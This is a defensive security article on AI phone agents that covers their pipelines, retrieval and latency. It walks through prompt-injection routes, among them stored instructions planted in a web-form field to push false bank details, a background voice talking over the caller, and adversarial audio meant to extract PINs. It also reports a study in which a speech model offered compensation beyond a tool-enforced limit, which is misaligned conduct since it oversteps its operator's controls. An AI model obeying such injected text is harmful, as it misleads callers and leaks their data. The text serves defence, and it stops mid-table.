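# Securing retrieval, quick replies and language models in AI phone agents

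## How an AI phone agent produces a reply

An AI phone agent is software that holds spoken conversations over the telephone, using a language model to choose or write at least some of what the caller hears. Companies use these agents for work that call-centre staff or keypad menus used to handle, such as booking appointments and answering questions about accounts. The general term is voice agent. Many voice agents are cascaded pipelines, which chain separate programs for speech recognition, language processing and speech synthesis. Others use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. Both kinds usually draw on company documents and can act on company systems, which makes them worth attacking.

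An invented electricity supplier, used here as an example, has an AI agent on its billing line. The line receives 10,000 calls a month and each caller speaks about 8 times, so the agent produces about 80,000 replies a month. The agent can search a knowledge base of 2,000 passages on tariffs, bills and payment rules, and each search returns five of them. The supplier has also written 40 scripted replies. The model can ask the supplier's software to run four functions, called tools, which look up a bill, write a note on an account, set up a payment plan and transfer the call to a person. A customer calls and asks why this month's bill is higher than last month's.

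### From sound to text

The question reaches the supplier's servers as telephone-quality audio, and a speech recogniser starts transcribing it while the caller is still talking. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The program sends the audio to the recogniser in 20 ms slices. The recogniser returns partial transcripts, which change as more sound arrives, and then a final transcript. Only the final transcript goes to the language model.

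The agent also has to detect when the caller has finished. The simplest rule is to wait for a fixed length of silence, which Qiu and colleagues set at 700 ms. People usually answer each other much faster. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was between 0 and 200 ms. But callers pause in the middle of account numbers, so an agent that waits only briefly can treat an unfinished number as complete. Popoca Moran and colleagues built the same freight-negotiating agent in three ways and played recorded lines to each over 77 calls. The Pipecat version required at least 0.2 s of silence and split the caller's lines 513 times, though it nearly always joined the pieces before answering. The LiveKit Agents version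 required 0.55 s and split lines only 43 times, but its detector added delay, waiting its maximum of 2.5 s in 31.2% of replies. *Building voice AI that can keep up with real conversations*, by Lukacsy and Jain, describes a Cisco agent that also checks for unfinished sequences of digits.

In a cascade, every component after the recogniser works from the transcript. In one of the Spanish test lines, the caller corrected himself from 18,000 pesos to 18,500, and in most of the cascades' calls the recogniser missed the "five hundred". The language model then repeated the wrong figure it had received. On the billing line, an error like that could end up in a payment plan.

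### Finding passages in the knowledge base

The transcript now serves as a search query. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding passages relevant to a question and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Before any call, a program splits the supplier's tariff sheets, payment rules and help pages into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, usually at headings or paragraph breaks. Each passage should be short enough to cover one topic but long enough to make sense alone, because a rule about late fees will mislead if it is separated from its exceptions. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

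During the call the same embedding model converts the caller's question, and the search compares the question's list with the stored ones. The telephone agent in *Toward Low-Latency End-to-End Voice Agents for Telecommunications* (2025) does this with an inner product over lists scaled to length one. For a question *q* and a passage *p* the score is

score(*q*, *p*) = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ

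which equals 1 when the two lists point the same way and drops as they diverge. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the bill question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), a passage on seasonal price changes at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96, and a passage on moving house at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36. The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the top *k*. On the billing line *k* is 5, a quarter of one per cent of the knowledge base.

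The score measures only how close a passage is in meaning to the query, not who wrote it or whether it is true, so a false explanation of high bills can outrank the correct one. A plain top-*k* rule also returns five passages even when none of the 2,000 answers the question. Because the query is a transcript, recognition errors carry over into the search. The telecom paper identifies abbreviations, proper nouns and technical terms as the usual sources of error.

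### The model's input and its tools

Ordinary software now assembles the input for the language model. On the billing line, this input consists of the supplier's instructions, descriptions of the four tools, the conversation so far, the five passages and the caller's latest question. In *Build a voice agent that won't go off script*, Campbell (2026) gives example instructions for a hotel receptionist built with LiveKit. The instructions state the agent's role, list what it can help with and what it should decline, and require short answers in plain text. These output rules are needed because a model inside a cascade has no other sign that it is on the telephone, and a caller might otherwise hear a table read aloud.

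The passages can explain why bills rise in winter, but they don't contain this customer's bill. So the model first outputs a request to run the bill lookup, with the account number filled in. The supplier's software runs the lookup and appends the result to the input, and the model runs a second time to write the answer. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) gives the order as final transcript, first model pass, tool, second model pass and speech. In the basic design, each step waits for the one before it. A tool result can also lead the model to make another request before it answers.

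### Speaking the answer

A speech synthesiser turns the model's text into sound. If it waited for the full text, the delays from each stage would add up. Qiu and colleagues give round figures of 400 ms for recognition, 800 ms for the model and 400 ms for synthesis, or 1,600 ms in all. They cut this to about 900 ms by streaming. A buffer collects the model's output until a sentence is complete, then sends that sentence to the synthesiser while the model produces the next one. The caller may therefore hear the first sentence before the last one exists, so a security check on the whole reply must either delay the speech or finish after the caller has heard part of it.

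Speech-to-speech models combine these stages. Many still produce text internally, but the company running the agent has less opportunity to intervene before the agent speaks. *What I've Learned Building Voice Applications* argues for text because it lets software check that a refund is allowed before a customer-service agent promises it.

The third agent that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested used GPT-Live, an OpenAI speech-to-speech model that hands tool requests to a separate text model and can keep talking while it waits. In 61 of its 77 calls, GPT-Live offered the carrier some compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 calls for Pipecat and 20 for LiveKit. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above the 21,000 limit, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. The researchers did not test these counts statistically, and the Pipecat and LiveKit cascades ran a different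 conversational model, so the architecture may not be the whole cause.

GPT-Live made errors on 2.9% of spoken amounts, against about 13% for each of the two cascades. Its median delay was only 171 ms shorter than Pipecat's, a difference that was not distinguishable from zero. A cascade, which is the design the billing line uses, therefore looks easier to police, but it makes more errors on spoken amounts.

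### The time budget

The supplier allows 1,000 ms for each reply, counted from when the system decides that the caller has finished to when the first sound leaves the supplier's servers. Recognition gets 200 ms, retrieval 100, the model's first output 400 and synthesis 150. That leaves 150 ms for anything else, including any guardrail (a separate check that can block or replace a reply). The 200 ms for recognition is cautious, because in the Spanish tests the recogniser finished before the end-of-turn detector in over 99% of replies, so most of its delay did not add to the reply time.

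The telecom paper offers measured figures to set beside this. It timed a full pipeline, retrieval included, on 500 recorded questions from two speakers.

| Stage | Billing-line budget (ms) | Telecom pipeline, mean (ms) | Telecom pipeline, slowest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 200 | 49 | 69 |
| Retrieval | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| Model and synthesis, up to the first sound | 550 | 678 | 1,482 |

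Recognition and retrieval take far less time than their budget allows, but the model and the synthesiser exceed theirs by 128 ms on average. If the paper's figure for first sound excludes recognition and retrieval, adding them gives a mean of 735 ms. That is within the billing line's total allowance, but the slowest reply exceeded the allowance by nearly half a second. The paper also reports that the model produced its first token (a word or a piece of one) in 106 ms on average, but this figure says little about how long a caller waits, because synthesis needs a full sentence. The first sound came 572 ms after the first token.

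The test conditions were also favourable. The pipeline ran small models on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and worked from audio files, with no telephone network and no reported wait for the end of a turn. Other published figures also leave out part of the delay. Qiu and colleagues report 755 ms to the first sound, but this excludes speech recognition, since the three parts they list (model, sentence buffer, synthesis) add up to exactly 755 ms. Their median recognition times would bring the total to about 1,100 ms. In *Reducing RAG Pipeline Latency for Real-Time Voice Conversations*, Chemmagate (2024), a product lead at the communications company Vonage, expects an optimised pipeline with retrieval to take up to 2.15 s, excluding networks.

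Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* distinguishes two measures of delay. The platform turn gap covers only the delay inside the voice agent platform, while the mouth-to-ear turn gap runs from the end of the caller's speech to the moment the reply reaches the caller's ear. The supplier's 1,000 ms is a platform figure. Lukacsy and Jain put the silence wait and the telephone network's return path at about 500 ms each, which raises the billing line's 850 ms to roughly 1,850 ms for the caller. Even that may be too low, since Popoca Moran and colleagues measured medians of 2.4 to 3.1 s on the listener's side without a telephone network. The delay Pipecat reported was 9% shorter than the listener's actual wait, and the delay LiveKit reported was 22% shorter.

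Tool calls add more delay. The bill lookup needs a second model pass, which adds 400 ms and brings the billing line's total to 1,250 ms, before counting the database's own time. In the Spanish tests, a tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 s in all three agents, more than any difference between them.

### Why designers prepare answers in advance

A faster model shortens the wait but tends to be less accurate. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of complete voice agents, the three most accurate cascades averaged more than 5 s on turns with a tool call, while two less accurate ones stayed below 2.7 s. Lukacsy and Jain, at Cisco, write that without some way to gain time, they would have to use much smaller models that follow instructions less well.

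An AI phone agent can reply sooner by generating several possible openings while the caller is still speaking and playing the best one as soon as the caller stops. A slower model then continues from that opening. Cisco reports delays of about 1.3 s over real telephone lines with this method, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

Such an opening is one form of quick reply, which is a short utterance prepared before it is needed and spoken without waiting for the main model's full answer. Quick replies range from fixed recordings to phrases that a second model writes during the call. Agora's *Talking while waiting* describes a service that starts the main model and a filler phrase at the same time. The caller hears the filler if the main model has no audio ready to play when a set waiting time runs out. Hugging Face's *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook* recommends loading finished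 audio for greetings and hold messages, which saves about 240 ms of synthesis on each such turn.

The gain is larger on the billing line, where a scripted reply with finished audio needs no retrieval, model output or synthesis, which removes 650 of the 850 ms. Some of the 40 scripts still need some synthesis because they have a slot, a gap that the software fills with a name or an amount during the call. A semantic cache, which reuses an earlier result when a new question is close enough in meaning, can save time on questions that no script covers.

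Fillers can also improve an agent's benchmark score without making it answer any sooner, because *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) counts a sentence like "Let me check on that" as a first response. More important for security, an opening chosen while the caller is still talking has not been checked against the complete question.

In text chat, quick replies are buttons for the user. Meta's *Quick replies*, the documentation for its Messenger platform, describes up to 13 of them above the typing area. Tapping one posts its title as the user's message. Advice written for these buttons does not apply to telephone quick replies, which supply words for the agent.

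### Instructions and data in one stream

When the model runs, the supplier's instructions, the five passages, the tool results and the caller's words are all tokens in a single sequence. The model computes a likely next token from everything before it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the output as if a firm boundary separated the two, although current models enforce no such boundary.

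Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command's structure before the user's input is added, so the database treats the input only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix doesn't transfer to language models because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from data, while ordinary language has no such grammar. Developers can mark untrusted passages with delimiters or labels, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls useful practice but not a hard boundary.

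Nobody knows yet whether anyone will build a model with such a boundary. The survey treats it as a research problem and lists candidate designs. David C thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he advises designers to limit the damage. On present evidence, his assumption is the safer one for anyone deploying a phone agent now.

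Prompt injection is text or speech that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used list of security risks, defines it more broadly as any prompt, even one humans cannot see, that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways.

In direct injection, the instructions come from the person talking to the agent. A caller to the billing line might claim to be a supplier's engineer and tell the agent to drop its payment rules. In indirect injection, the instructions come from content the agent reads. David C's example is a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden sentence telling the recruiter's model to approve it. On the billing line, a knowledge-base passage copied from an outside page could contain an instruction to the agent. The caller whose question retrieves that passage may have no part in the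 attack.

Stored injection is indirect injection saved in a record or document. It takes effect in later calls, often other people's. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes an attacker writing instructions into a customer-service database, in a field meant for feedback or delivery details. When a member of staff later asks a model to summarise the customer's record, the model sends out a phishing email. A telephone caller can plant instructions by speaking. If the billing agent writes the caller's words into an account note, the model receives them as part of the record when a later call loads the note.

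In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat whether an injection is stored as a separate question from how it is delivered, since both direct and indirect injections can outlast the session in which they arrive. They tested this with 486 cases on text-based agents for shopping, travel and finance. In each case, the agent received an attacker's request in one session, then an ordinary request in a new session that kept only the saved state. Averaged over five models, the attack reached its goal in 41.9% of cases. The agent saved the malicious content 77.4% of the time, later sessions loaded the saved content 86.3% of the time, and the loaded content had its effect 64.6% of the time. Attacks that planted false facts succeeded more often (73.6%) than attacks that aimed to change the agent's actions (35.5%).

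Those rates can't be taken as predictions for a telephone agent, which has different tools and receives attackers' words through a speech recogniser. But the billing line has what the attack needs, which is a tool that writes notes and later calls in which the agent reads them.

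## Listing where untrusted content enters a call

Account notes are only one way outsiders' words reach the billing agent. To secure the line, the supplier needs to list every such route, covering all text that the language model reads or the speech synthesiser speaks. A team that skips this step can easily guard against the caller while trusting whatever is in the company's own databases.

### Building the inventory

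The easiest way to find where untrusted content enters a call is to work backwards from real inputs. An engineer places test calls that use each tool, several scripts and a range of knowledge-base subjects. For each call, the engineer saves the model's complete input on every pass and all the text sent to the synthesiser, then traces each piece back to whoever wrote it. If a piece came from the customer database, the engineer also needs to find out who typed, spoke or imported it.

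Saved inputs also show text that nobody requested, which a design diagram may omit. If the supplier's software recognises a caller's number and loads the matching record, the model may have that record in its input before the caller speaks.

Each text gets a row with four columns: who can write it, whether anyone reviews it, whose calls it reaches and what it can cause.

The column for writers should include everyone who can add or change text in a source, however unlikely they are to do so. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* advises developers to consider the risk of letting anyone who has ever had write access to a source communicate directly with the model, and possibly with its users. Past access counts because a contractor's text can stay in a help article long after the contractor has left. Some writers need no special access. In NVIDIA's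 example, an application collects people's favourite books through a web form and answers questions about them. An attacker types an instruction in the title field, and the application later gives the attacker's chosen book as somebody else's favourite. Attackers can also plant text on wikis and other sites whose content developers are likely to copy into their systems.

The review column should record when the review happens and what the reviewer sees. An editor who checks a web page on the day of import will miss a change that the site's owner makes a week later. The editor may also miss text that is already on the page but invisible. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes a CV with instructions in white text on a white background, which a reader can't see but a text-extraction program copies with the rest.

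Most of what can go wrong on the billing line falls under four outcomes: a false statement to the caller, a disclosure of someone's data, a tool call that changes something, and a new stored record. The stored record is listed separately because it adds a new text to the inventory.

| Text | Who can write it | Review before use | Whose calls it reaches | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller speech | The caller, and anyone audible nearby | None | This call, and later ones if the agent saves it | Disclosure, tool call, stored record |
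| Customer name field | Whoever fills in the sign-up form | None | Calls on that account | False statement, tool call |
| Earlier call notes | Staff, and callers whose words the agent saves | None for the agent's notes | Later calls on that account | False statement, disclosure, tool call |
| Help articles | The supplier's writers, and anyone else with editing access | An editor checks each change | All calls on the subject | False statement, tool call |
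| Imported web pages | The outside site's owner, and its users if it accepts comments | A check at import, none after updates | All calls on the subject | False statement, tool call |
| Tool results | Billing software for amounts, outsiders for free-text comments | Automatic checks on amounts, none on comments | Calls on that account | False statement, disclosure, tool call |
| Slot values | Whoever can change the record that fills the slot | A format check at most | Calls that use the script | False statement in approved wording |
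| Cached answers | The model, when it answered an earlier caller | None | All callers with a similar question | False statement, disclosure |

Some of these rows are easy to misjudge. A name field can carry an attack even though it looks too short, because the form may accept far more than a name. The software both places the field in the model's input and speaks it in the greeting. The tool-results row is better split by field, since one lookup can return both an amount that the supplier calculated and a comment that a stranger typed.

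Slot values and cached answers can go to the synthesiser without the model reading them during the call, so even a model that resists manipulation well can't prevent a wrong amount in a scripted sentence.

### From a web form to a later call

The supplier's website has a form for customers who are moving house. It has fields for an account number, a moving date and "anything else we should know", and it doesn't require a login. An outsider enters a stranger's account number and, in the last field, writes a message telling the agent that this customer should now pay into a different bank account. Overnight, the supplier's software copies the form into the customer's record.

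Three weeks later, the customer calls about a bill, and the agent runs the bill lookup. It returns the amount due and recent comments on the account, so the outsider's message enters the model's input as part of a result from the supplier's own system. If the model uses it, the agent gives the customer false payment details on a number she knows is genuine.

The attacker never made a call, and the customer did nothing unusual. Perfect identity checks and transcription would not have prevented the attack. It depended on a form open to anyone, software that copied the comment into the customer's record, a lookup that returned it, a model that treated it as true, and the lack of any later check on payment details. Changing any one of these would have stopped the attack. The lookup is probably the easiest to change, because an agent answering a question about a bill has little use for a comment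 about moving house.

In 2025, researchers showed that a route of this type worked in Salesforce Agentforce, a commercial platform for building AI agents that work with customer records, though the product was not a phone agent. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the security company Noma Security reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected organisations that had switched on Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns website form entries into records of possible customers.

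In the attack described in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025), the attacker put instructions in the form's Description field. When an employee later had the agent process that lead, the agent read the instructions along with the rest of the record. The field had plenty of room for them, with a limit of 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025).

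Getting the data out took a further step. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about prompt injection, classes ForcedLeak as image exfiltration, in which the agent's reply contains an image address with stolen data in it. When the user's software tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker. A Content Security Policy, which limits the sites that a web page can contact, should prevent this. But *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) quotes a passage that lists a way round that policy among the weaknesses, along with poor validation of context and an overly permissive model.

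Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and re-securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. These changes stop the agent from sending data to an unknown site. They don't stop strangers from writing to the record, so Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, also passes on advice to validate and sanitise any field that outsiders can fill in.

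Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He argues that only removing one of the three reliably prevents this kind of data theft, and he considers the way to send data out generally the easiest to remove.

The same leak would fail on the billing line because an ordinary phone call doesn't load images. The planted comment could still mislead the customer or lead the agent to set up a payment plan, and a list of trusted web addresses would prevent neither. If the attacker is the person on the phone, the agent leaks the data by saying it aloud. ForcedLeak is good evidence that text from a public form can reach a model's input, but it doesn't show how often a phone agent would act on that text. The press accounts describe what attackers could have done, not a known theft.

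### Ranking the entries

The supplier can't fix everything at once, so it needs an order of work. Call volumes give an estimate of reach. Suppose an imported page on late fees contains a poisoned passage, and callers raise late fees in 3% of calls. Then

calls reached = calls per month × share of calls on the subject × days in place ÷ 30

With 10,000 calls a month, the passage reaches about 300 calls, or 10 a day, if it stays in place all month. If the supplier removes it after ten days, it reaches about 100. A weekly check of the knowledge base that reliably found the passage would limit it to about 70 calls, while a monthly check could let it reach all 300.

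These figures are upper limits for that level of traffic, because they assume the search returns the passage every time and the model always repeats it. If tests showed that the passage appeared among the top five in 80% of late-fee calls, and that the model repeated its claim in half of those, about 120 callers a month would hear it. Until someone runs such tests, planning with the upper limit is safer.

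A practical rule is to sort the rows by the worst harm each can cause, then by reach within each level of harm. If two rows are still close, the one without a review goes first. Sorting by reach alone would put the house-moving comment near the bottom because it affects one customer who might call twice a year, even though the attacker chose her and she could lose money. Multiplying reach by a harm score doesn't solve this, because nobody can say how many wrong answers about opening hours equal one stolen payment.

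Under this rule, imported web pages rank near the top of the billing line's list because they can prompt a tool call, they reach every caller who raises the subject, and nobody checks them after an update. Help articles have the same reach and can cause the same harm, but they rank lower because an editor checks each change.

The formula doesn't fit caller speech, because the number of attempts the supplier permits matters more than the line's monthly traffic. Each attempt affects one call, but an attacker can call again as often as the line allows and give a different account number each time. Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 calls has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

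### Matching the inventory to OWASP's categories

Auditors and corporate customers often expect risks to be listed under standard headings, which for language models usually come from OWASP. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. Four of its categories cover most of the billing line's inventory. The category numbers below follow the comparison of editions in *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from Respan, which sells testing tools.

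| Category | 2026 number | 2025 number | Where it appears in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Every text that the model reads |
| Excessive agency | LLM03 | LLM06 | Tool calls and stored records in the last column |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM09 | LLM08 | Help articles, imported web pages, cached answers |
| Improper output handling | LLM10 | LLM05 | Model output that becomes speech, a note or a tool request |

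Three of the four numbers changed, so every finding should include the year of the list it uses. In a 2025 report, LLM06 means excessive agency, but in the 2026 list it means unbounded consumption, which covers runaway costs and overload.

Vector and embedding weaknesses concern the similarity search. Respan notes that the category also covers semantic caches, and that many of these attacks succeed even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. A false passage about late fees can therefore belong here even if nothing in it looks like a command. It would also fit under data and model poisoning (LLM05 in 2026), which includes retrieved data.

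Excessive agency concerns what happens after something misleads the model. Respan attributes it to too many functions, overly broad permissions, and too much freedom to act without confirmation. On the billing line, for example, a payment plan might start before the customer has agreed to it. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and putting enforceable controls on what a system can access, decide and do. The inventory's last column shows where the supplier needs those controls.

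A single attack often falls under several categories. The house-moving comment is prompt injection when the model follows it, excessive agency if the agent then sets up a payment plan, and improper output handling if the false bank details go to the synthesiser unchecked. Filing it under only one category could leave nobody responsible for the other weaknesses.

A second OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, also applies to earlier call notes. It covers systems that use tools and keep memory between sessions, and its entry ASI06 is Memory and Context Poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, cites Cisco research on how a routine developer workflow in the coding agent Claude Code could turn into a persistent prompt injection. The billing agent has both tools and stored notes, so the supplier should use both lists.

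OWASP's order is a poor substitute for the supplier's own ranking. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), three-quarters of the weight came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from incident records. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to effective defence, which is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks went unnoticed or unreported. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Anyone running a billing line that quotes amounts and deadlines has reason to take the misinformation incidents seriously, whatever the category's final position.

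### What the categories miss on a phone line

Stewart (2025) complains in *Red Teaming Voice AI*, first published by the security vendor TrojAI, that typical AI frameworks can't handle speech that sounds harmless to people but makes an application behave unsafely. This criticism applies less to OWASP's list now that the 2026 edition counts instructions hidden in audio as prompt injection. The larger gap in the list is now its coverage of what the agent says.

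Improper output handling means passing model output to another component without enough validation. The components Respan and Invicti name are browsers, back-end systems, terminals, code editors and programs that load outside content automatically. Neither lists speech synthesisers. Encoding text can make a browser display it instead of running it, but it can't protect a person who hears a wrong bank account number and writes it down.

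OWASP's category also applies only to model output, so it leaves out part of the quick-reply system. When a script inserts a name or an amount directly from a customer record, the text reaches the caller without the model producing it. An assessor who works only from OWASP's definition could miss that text, even though a stranger may have filled in the record.

A phone agent that streams its answer may also have spoken the first sentence before its checks finish, whereas a web application can hold the reply until they do. None of the ten categories deals with this timing problem directly. The supplier can cover both gaps by adding two columns to the inventory, one for whether a text can reach the synthesiser without passing through the model, and one for whether the text can be checked before the caller hears it.

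## Handling what the caller says and what the system hears

The billing line's inventory lists caller speech in a single row, but sound on the line can mislead the agent in four ways. The caller may openly speak instructions. The speech recogniser may get a word wrong. Another person or a recording may be audible behind the caller. An attacker may have altered the audio so that a model detects something in it that a human listener would not.

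These problems leave different traces, so an engineer who investigates a bad call from its transcript will find some of them and miss others.

| What happens | Cascaded pipeline | Speech-to-speech model | Does a transcript reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller openly speaks instructions | The model receives the words as text | The model receives the words and the tone | The words, but not the tone |
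| The system mishears a word | The wrong word enters the search, the answer and any tool request | The model may misunderstand without leaving a written trace | It shows a wrong word that may look normal |
| Another voice is audible | The recogniser may merge both voices into one text | The model takes in both voices | Often the words, but not who spoke them |
| An attacker has altered the audio | The recogniser has to write the attacker's words for the attack to work | The model can act on content that nobody wrote down | In a cascade, yes. Beside a speech-to-speech model, a separate transcript may show only harmless speech |

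Transcripts can be wrong, so when a call changes an account, the supplier should keep the recording for as long as privacy law permits.

### Instructions spoken openly

A caller might attempt direct injection by posing as one of the supplier's engineers. In a cascade, the model receives her words as text, which text guardrails can examine. A speech-to-speech model also processes how she says them, and *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found that changing the tone of spoken requests made an existing attack more successful on all three models it tested.

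The supplier can protect itself from such speeches without recognising every one. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of agents that take in sound, explain that perceiving speech doesn't establish where it came from, whether the speaker was addressing the agent or whether the speaker has the authority to instruct it. Software outside the model should therefore limit what a call can do, and nothing a caller says about her job should change those limits. The public number should have no staff mode, not even one unlocked by a secret phrase.

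A familiar voice does not prove who is calling. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for voice agents that uses no stored voiceprints, partly because attackers can fool speaker recognition by imitating a voice.

This rule inconveniences honest callers. Real engineers need a separate system for their work, and a woman calling on behalf of her elderly father has to pass the same identity checks as a stranger or wait for a staff member.

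### A misheard word and the wrong policy

Recognition errors can do damage without an attacker. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) measured how they affect retrieval by turning 3,000 questions from three public test sets into synthetic speech in four English accents. Bao transcribed the speech with Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, and compared the resulting answers with those from the original text.

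The billing line uses plain top-*k* retrieval. With that method, answer scores on one test set fell from 0.468 to 0.331 (1 is perfect) for the synthetic Nigerian accent. Whisper got about one word in six wrong in that speech (a word error rate of 17.1%). On the same test set, wrongly transcribed names accounted for 87 to 96% of the questions that changed from right to wrong, depending on the retrieval method. More elaborate retrieval methods gave better answers overall, but their scores fell more because of recognition errors.

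Bao's questions required facts from several documents, and the synthetic speech didn't pass through a telephone network, so the size of these losses can't be applied to short billing questions. But the finding about names probably does apply, because a transcript with only one wrong word can still lead to the wrong policy if that word identifies the policy.

Suppose a customer on the billing line says, "My account's eighty pounds in credit. What happens now?" and the recogniser transcribes "in credit" as "in debit". The error moves the supplier's refund rule from first in the search ranking, with a similarity score of 0.83, to sixth, at 0.74, behind five passages about arrears. The search returns only five passages, so the refund rule doesn't reach the model. The agent tells a customer whom the supplier owes £80 that she must pay £80 within 14 days, and offers her a payment plan. Someone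 reading the transcript later would see a sensible answer to the question as written.

A read-back can catch the error after the search and before the answer. The agent asks, "So you owe us eighty pounds, is that right?" and the customer replies, "No, you owe me." The wording matters because "debit" and "credit" can sound alike to the customer too, and she might have said yes to "You're in debit, is that right?"

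After the correction, the software should remove the five arrears passages from the model's input and search again. Otherwise they could still influence the answer. In this example the supplier can also check the balance more easily with the bill lookup, which returns the true figure. It makes more sense to ask the caller about things the supplier's records don't contain, such as the monthly payment she can afford.

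### Other voices on the line

A phone can pick up speech from a nearby television, colleague or recording. In a cascade, the language model receives this speech as if the caller had said it, unless the recogniser labels speakers. A speech-to-speech model receives the mixed sound and may follow either voice.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an outsider's instruction overlaps with a user's speech. They gave mixed recordings to 11 models that accept audio and can request tools, using simulated tools. The attacker had no access to the models' internals. On average, the models followed the outsider's instruction in 49% of attempts, with success ranging from 6% to 82% depending on how the attacker disguised the instruction. Another language model helped judge the outcomes, which may have introduced errors.

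Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. Flash-Lite's lower rate doesn't make it a safer choice, because that rate may partly reflect a general failure to follow speech. With no attack under way, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of users' instructions, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers also played the attacks aloud in rooms. At half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the sound source faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. On a commercial smartphone, one attack made the assistant share the user's live location. None of these tests used a telephone call. A handset's noise suppression and the network's compression might weaken a background voice, but the researchers measured neither effect.

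A defence called CADV separates the voices in the recording and checks whether the second voice differs from the main speaker's. It then transcribes the second voice and blocks the request only if the transcript contains meaningful words. This reduced the success rate of the most successful attack from 82% to 34%, and that of another from 71% to 2%. CADV is less reliable when the attacker replays the user's own voice or clones it well.

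The main drawback is false alarms. In tests with harmless instructions and recorded background noise, CADV raised no false alarms in 200 tests at a public station, but it wrongly flagged 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. If a caller to a billing line spoke eight times from a room like that, and each utterance had an independent 35% chance of a false alarm, she would have a 97% chance of at least one during the call. The supplier should therefore run the check only on utterances that would change an account, and respond to an alarm with a question instead of a refusal.

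### Audio altered to mislead a model

Some attacks hide an instruction in audio that sounds ordinary to a listener. Recent research mainly targets audio language models, which include speech-to-speech models and models that take in audio but answer only in text.

Compression does not stop every audio attack, though until recently it looked like a useful defence. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reported successful attacks on the model Qwen2-Audio with altered audio from a laptop speaker. According to Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), this kind of attack almost completely failed after compression by a neural codec, a program that learns to encode sound compactly. They then developed CodecAttack, which survives several types of compression.

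In one of their scenarios, an attacker calls a bank's AI phone agent with what sounds like a routine request, such as a balance inquiry, but has altered the audio to try to make the model disclose a PIN or confirm a transfer. The attacker needs full access to a copy of the model beforehand but doesn't change the bank's system. The researchers made 50 attempts on each of three open models and counted an attempt as successful if the attacker's chosen text appeared word for word in the model's output. The tests didn't involve a bank account or a working payment tool.

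| Model | No compression | Opus, 64 kbps | Opus, 16 kbps | AAC, 64 to 192 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 88% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82% | 76% | 36% | 54–66% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 44% | 40% | 2% | 0% |

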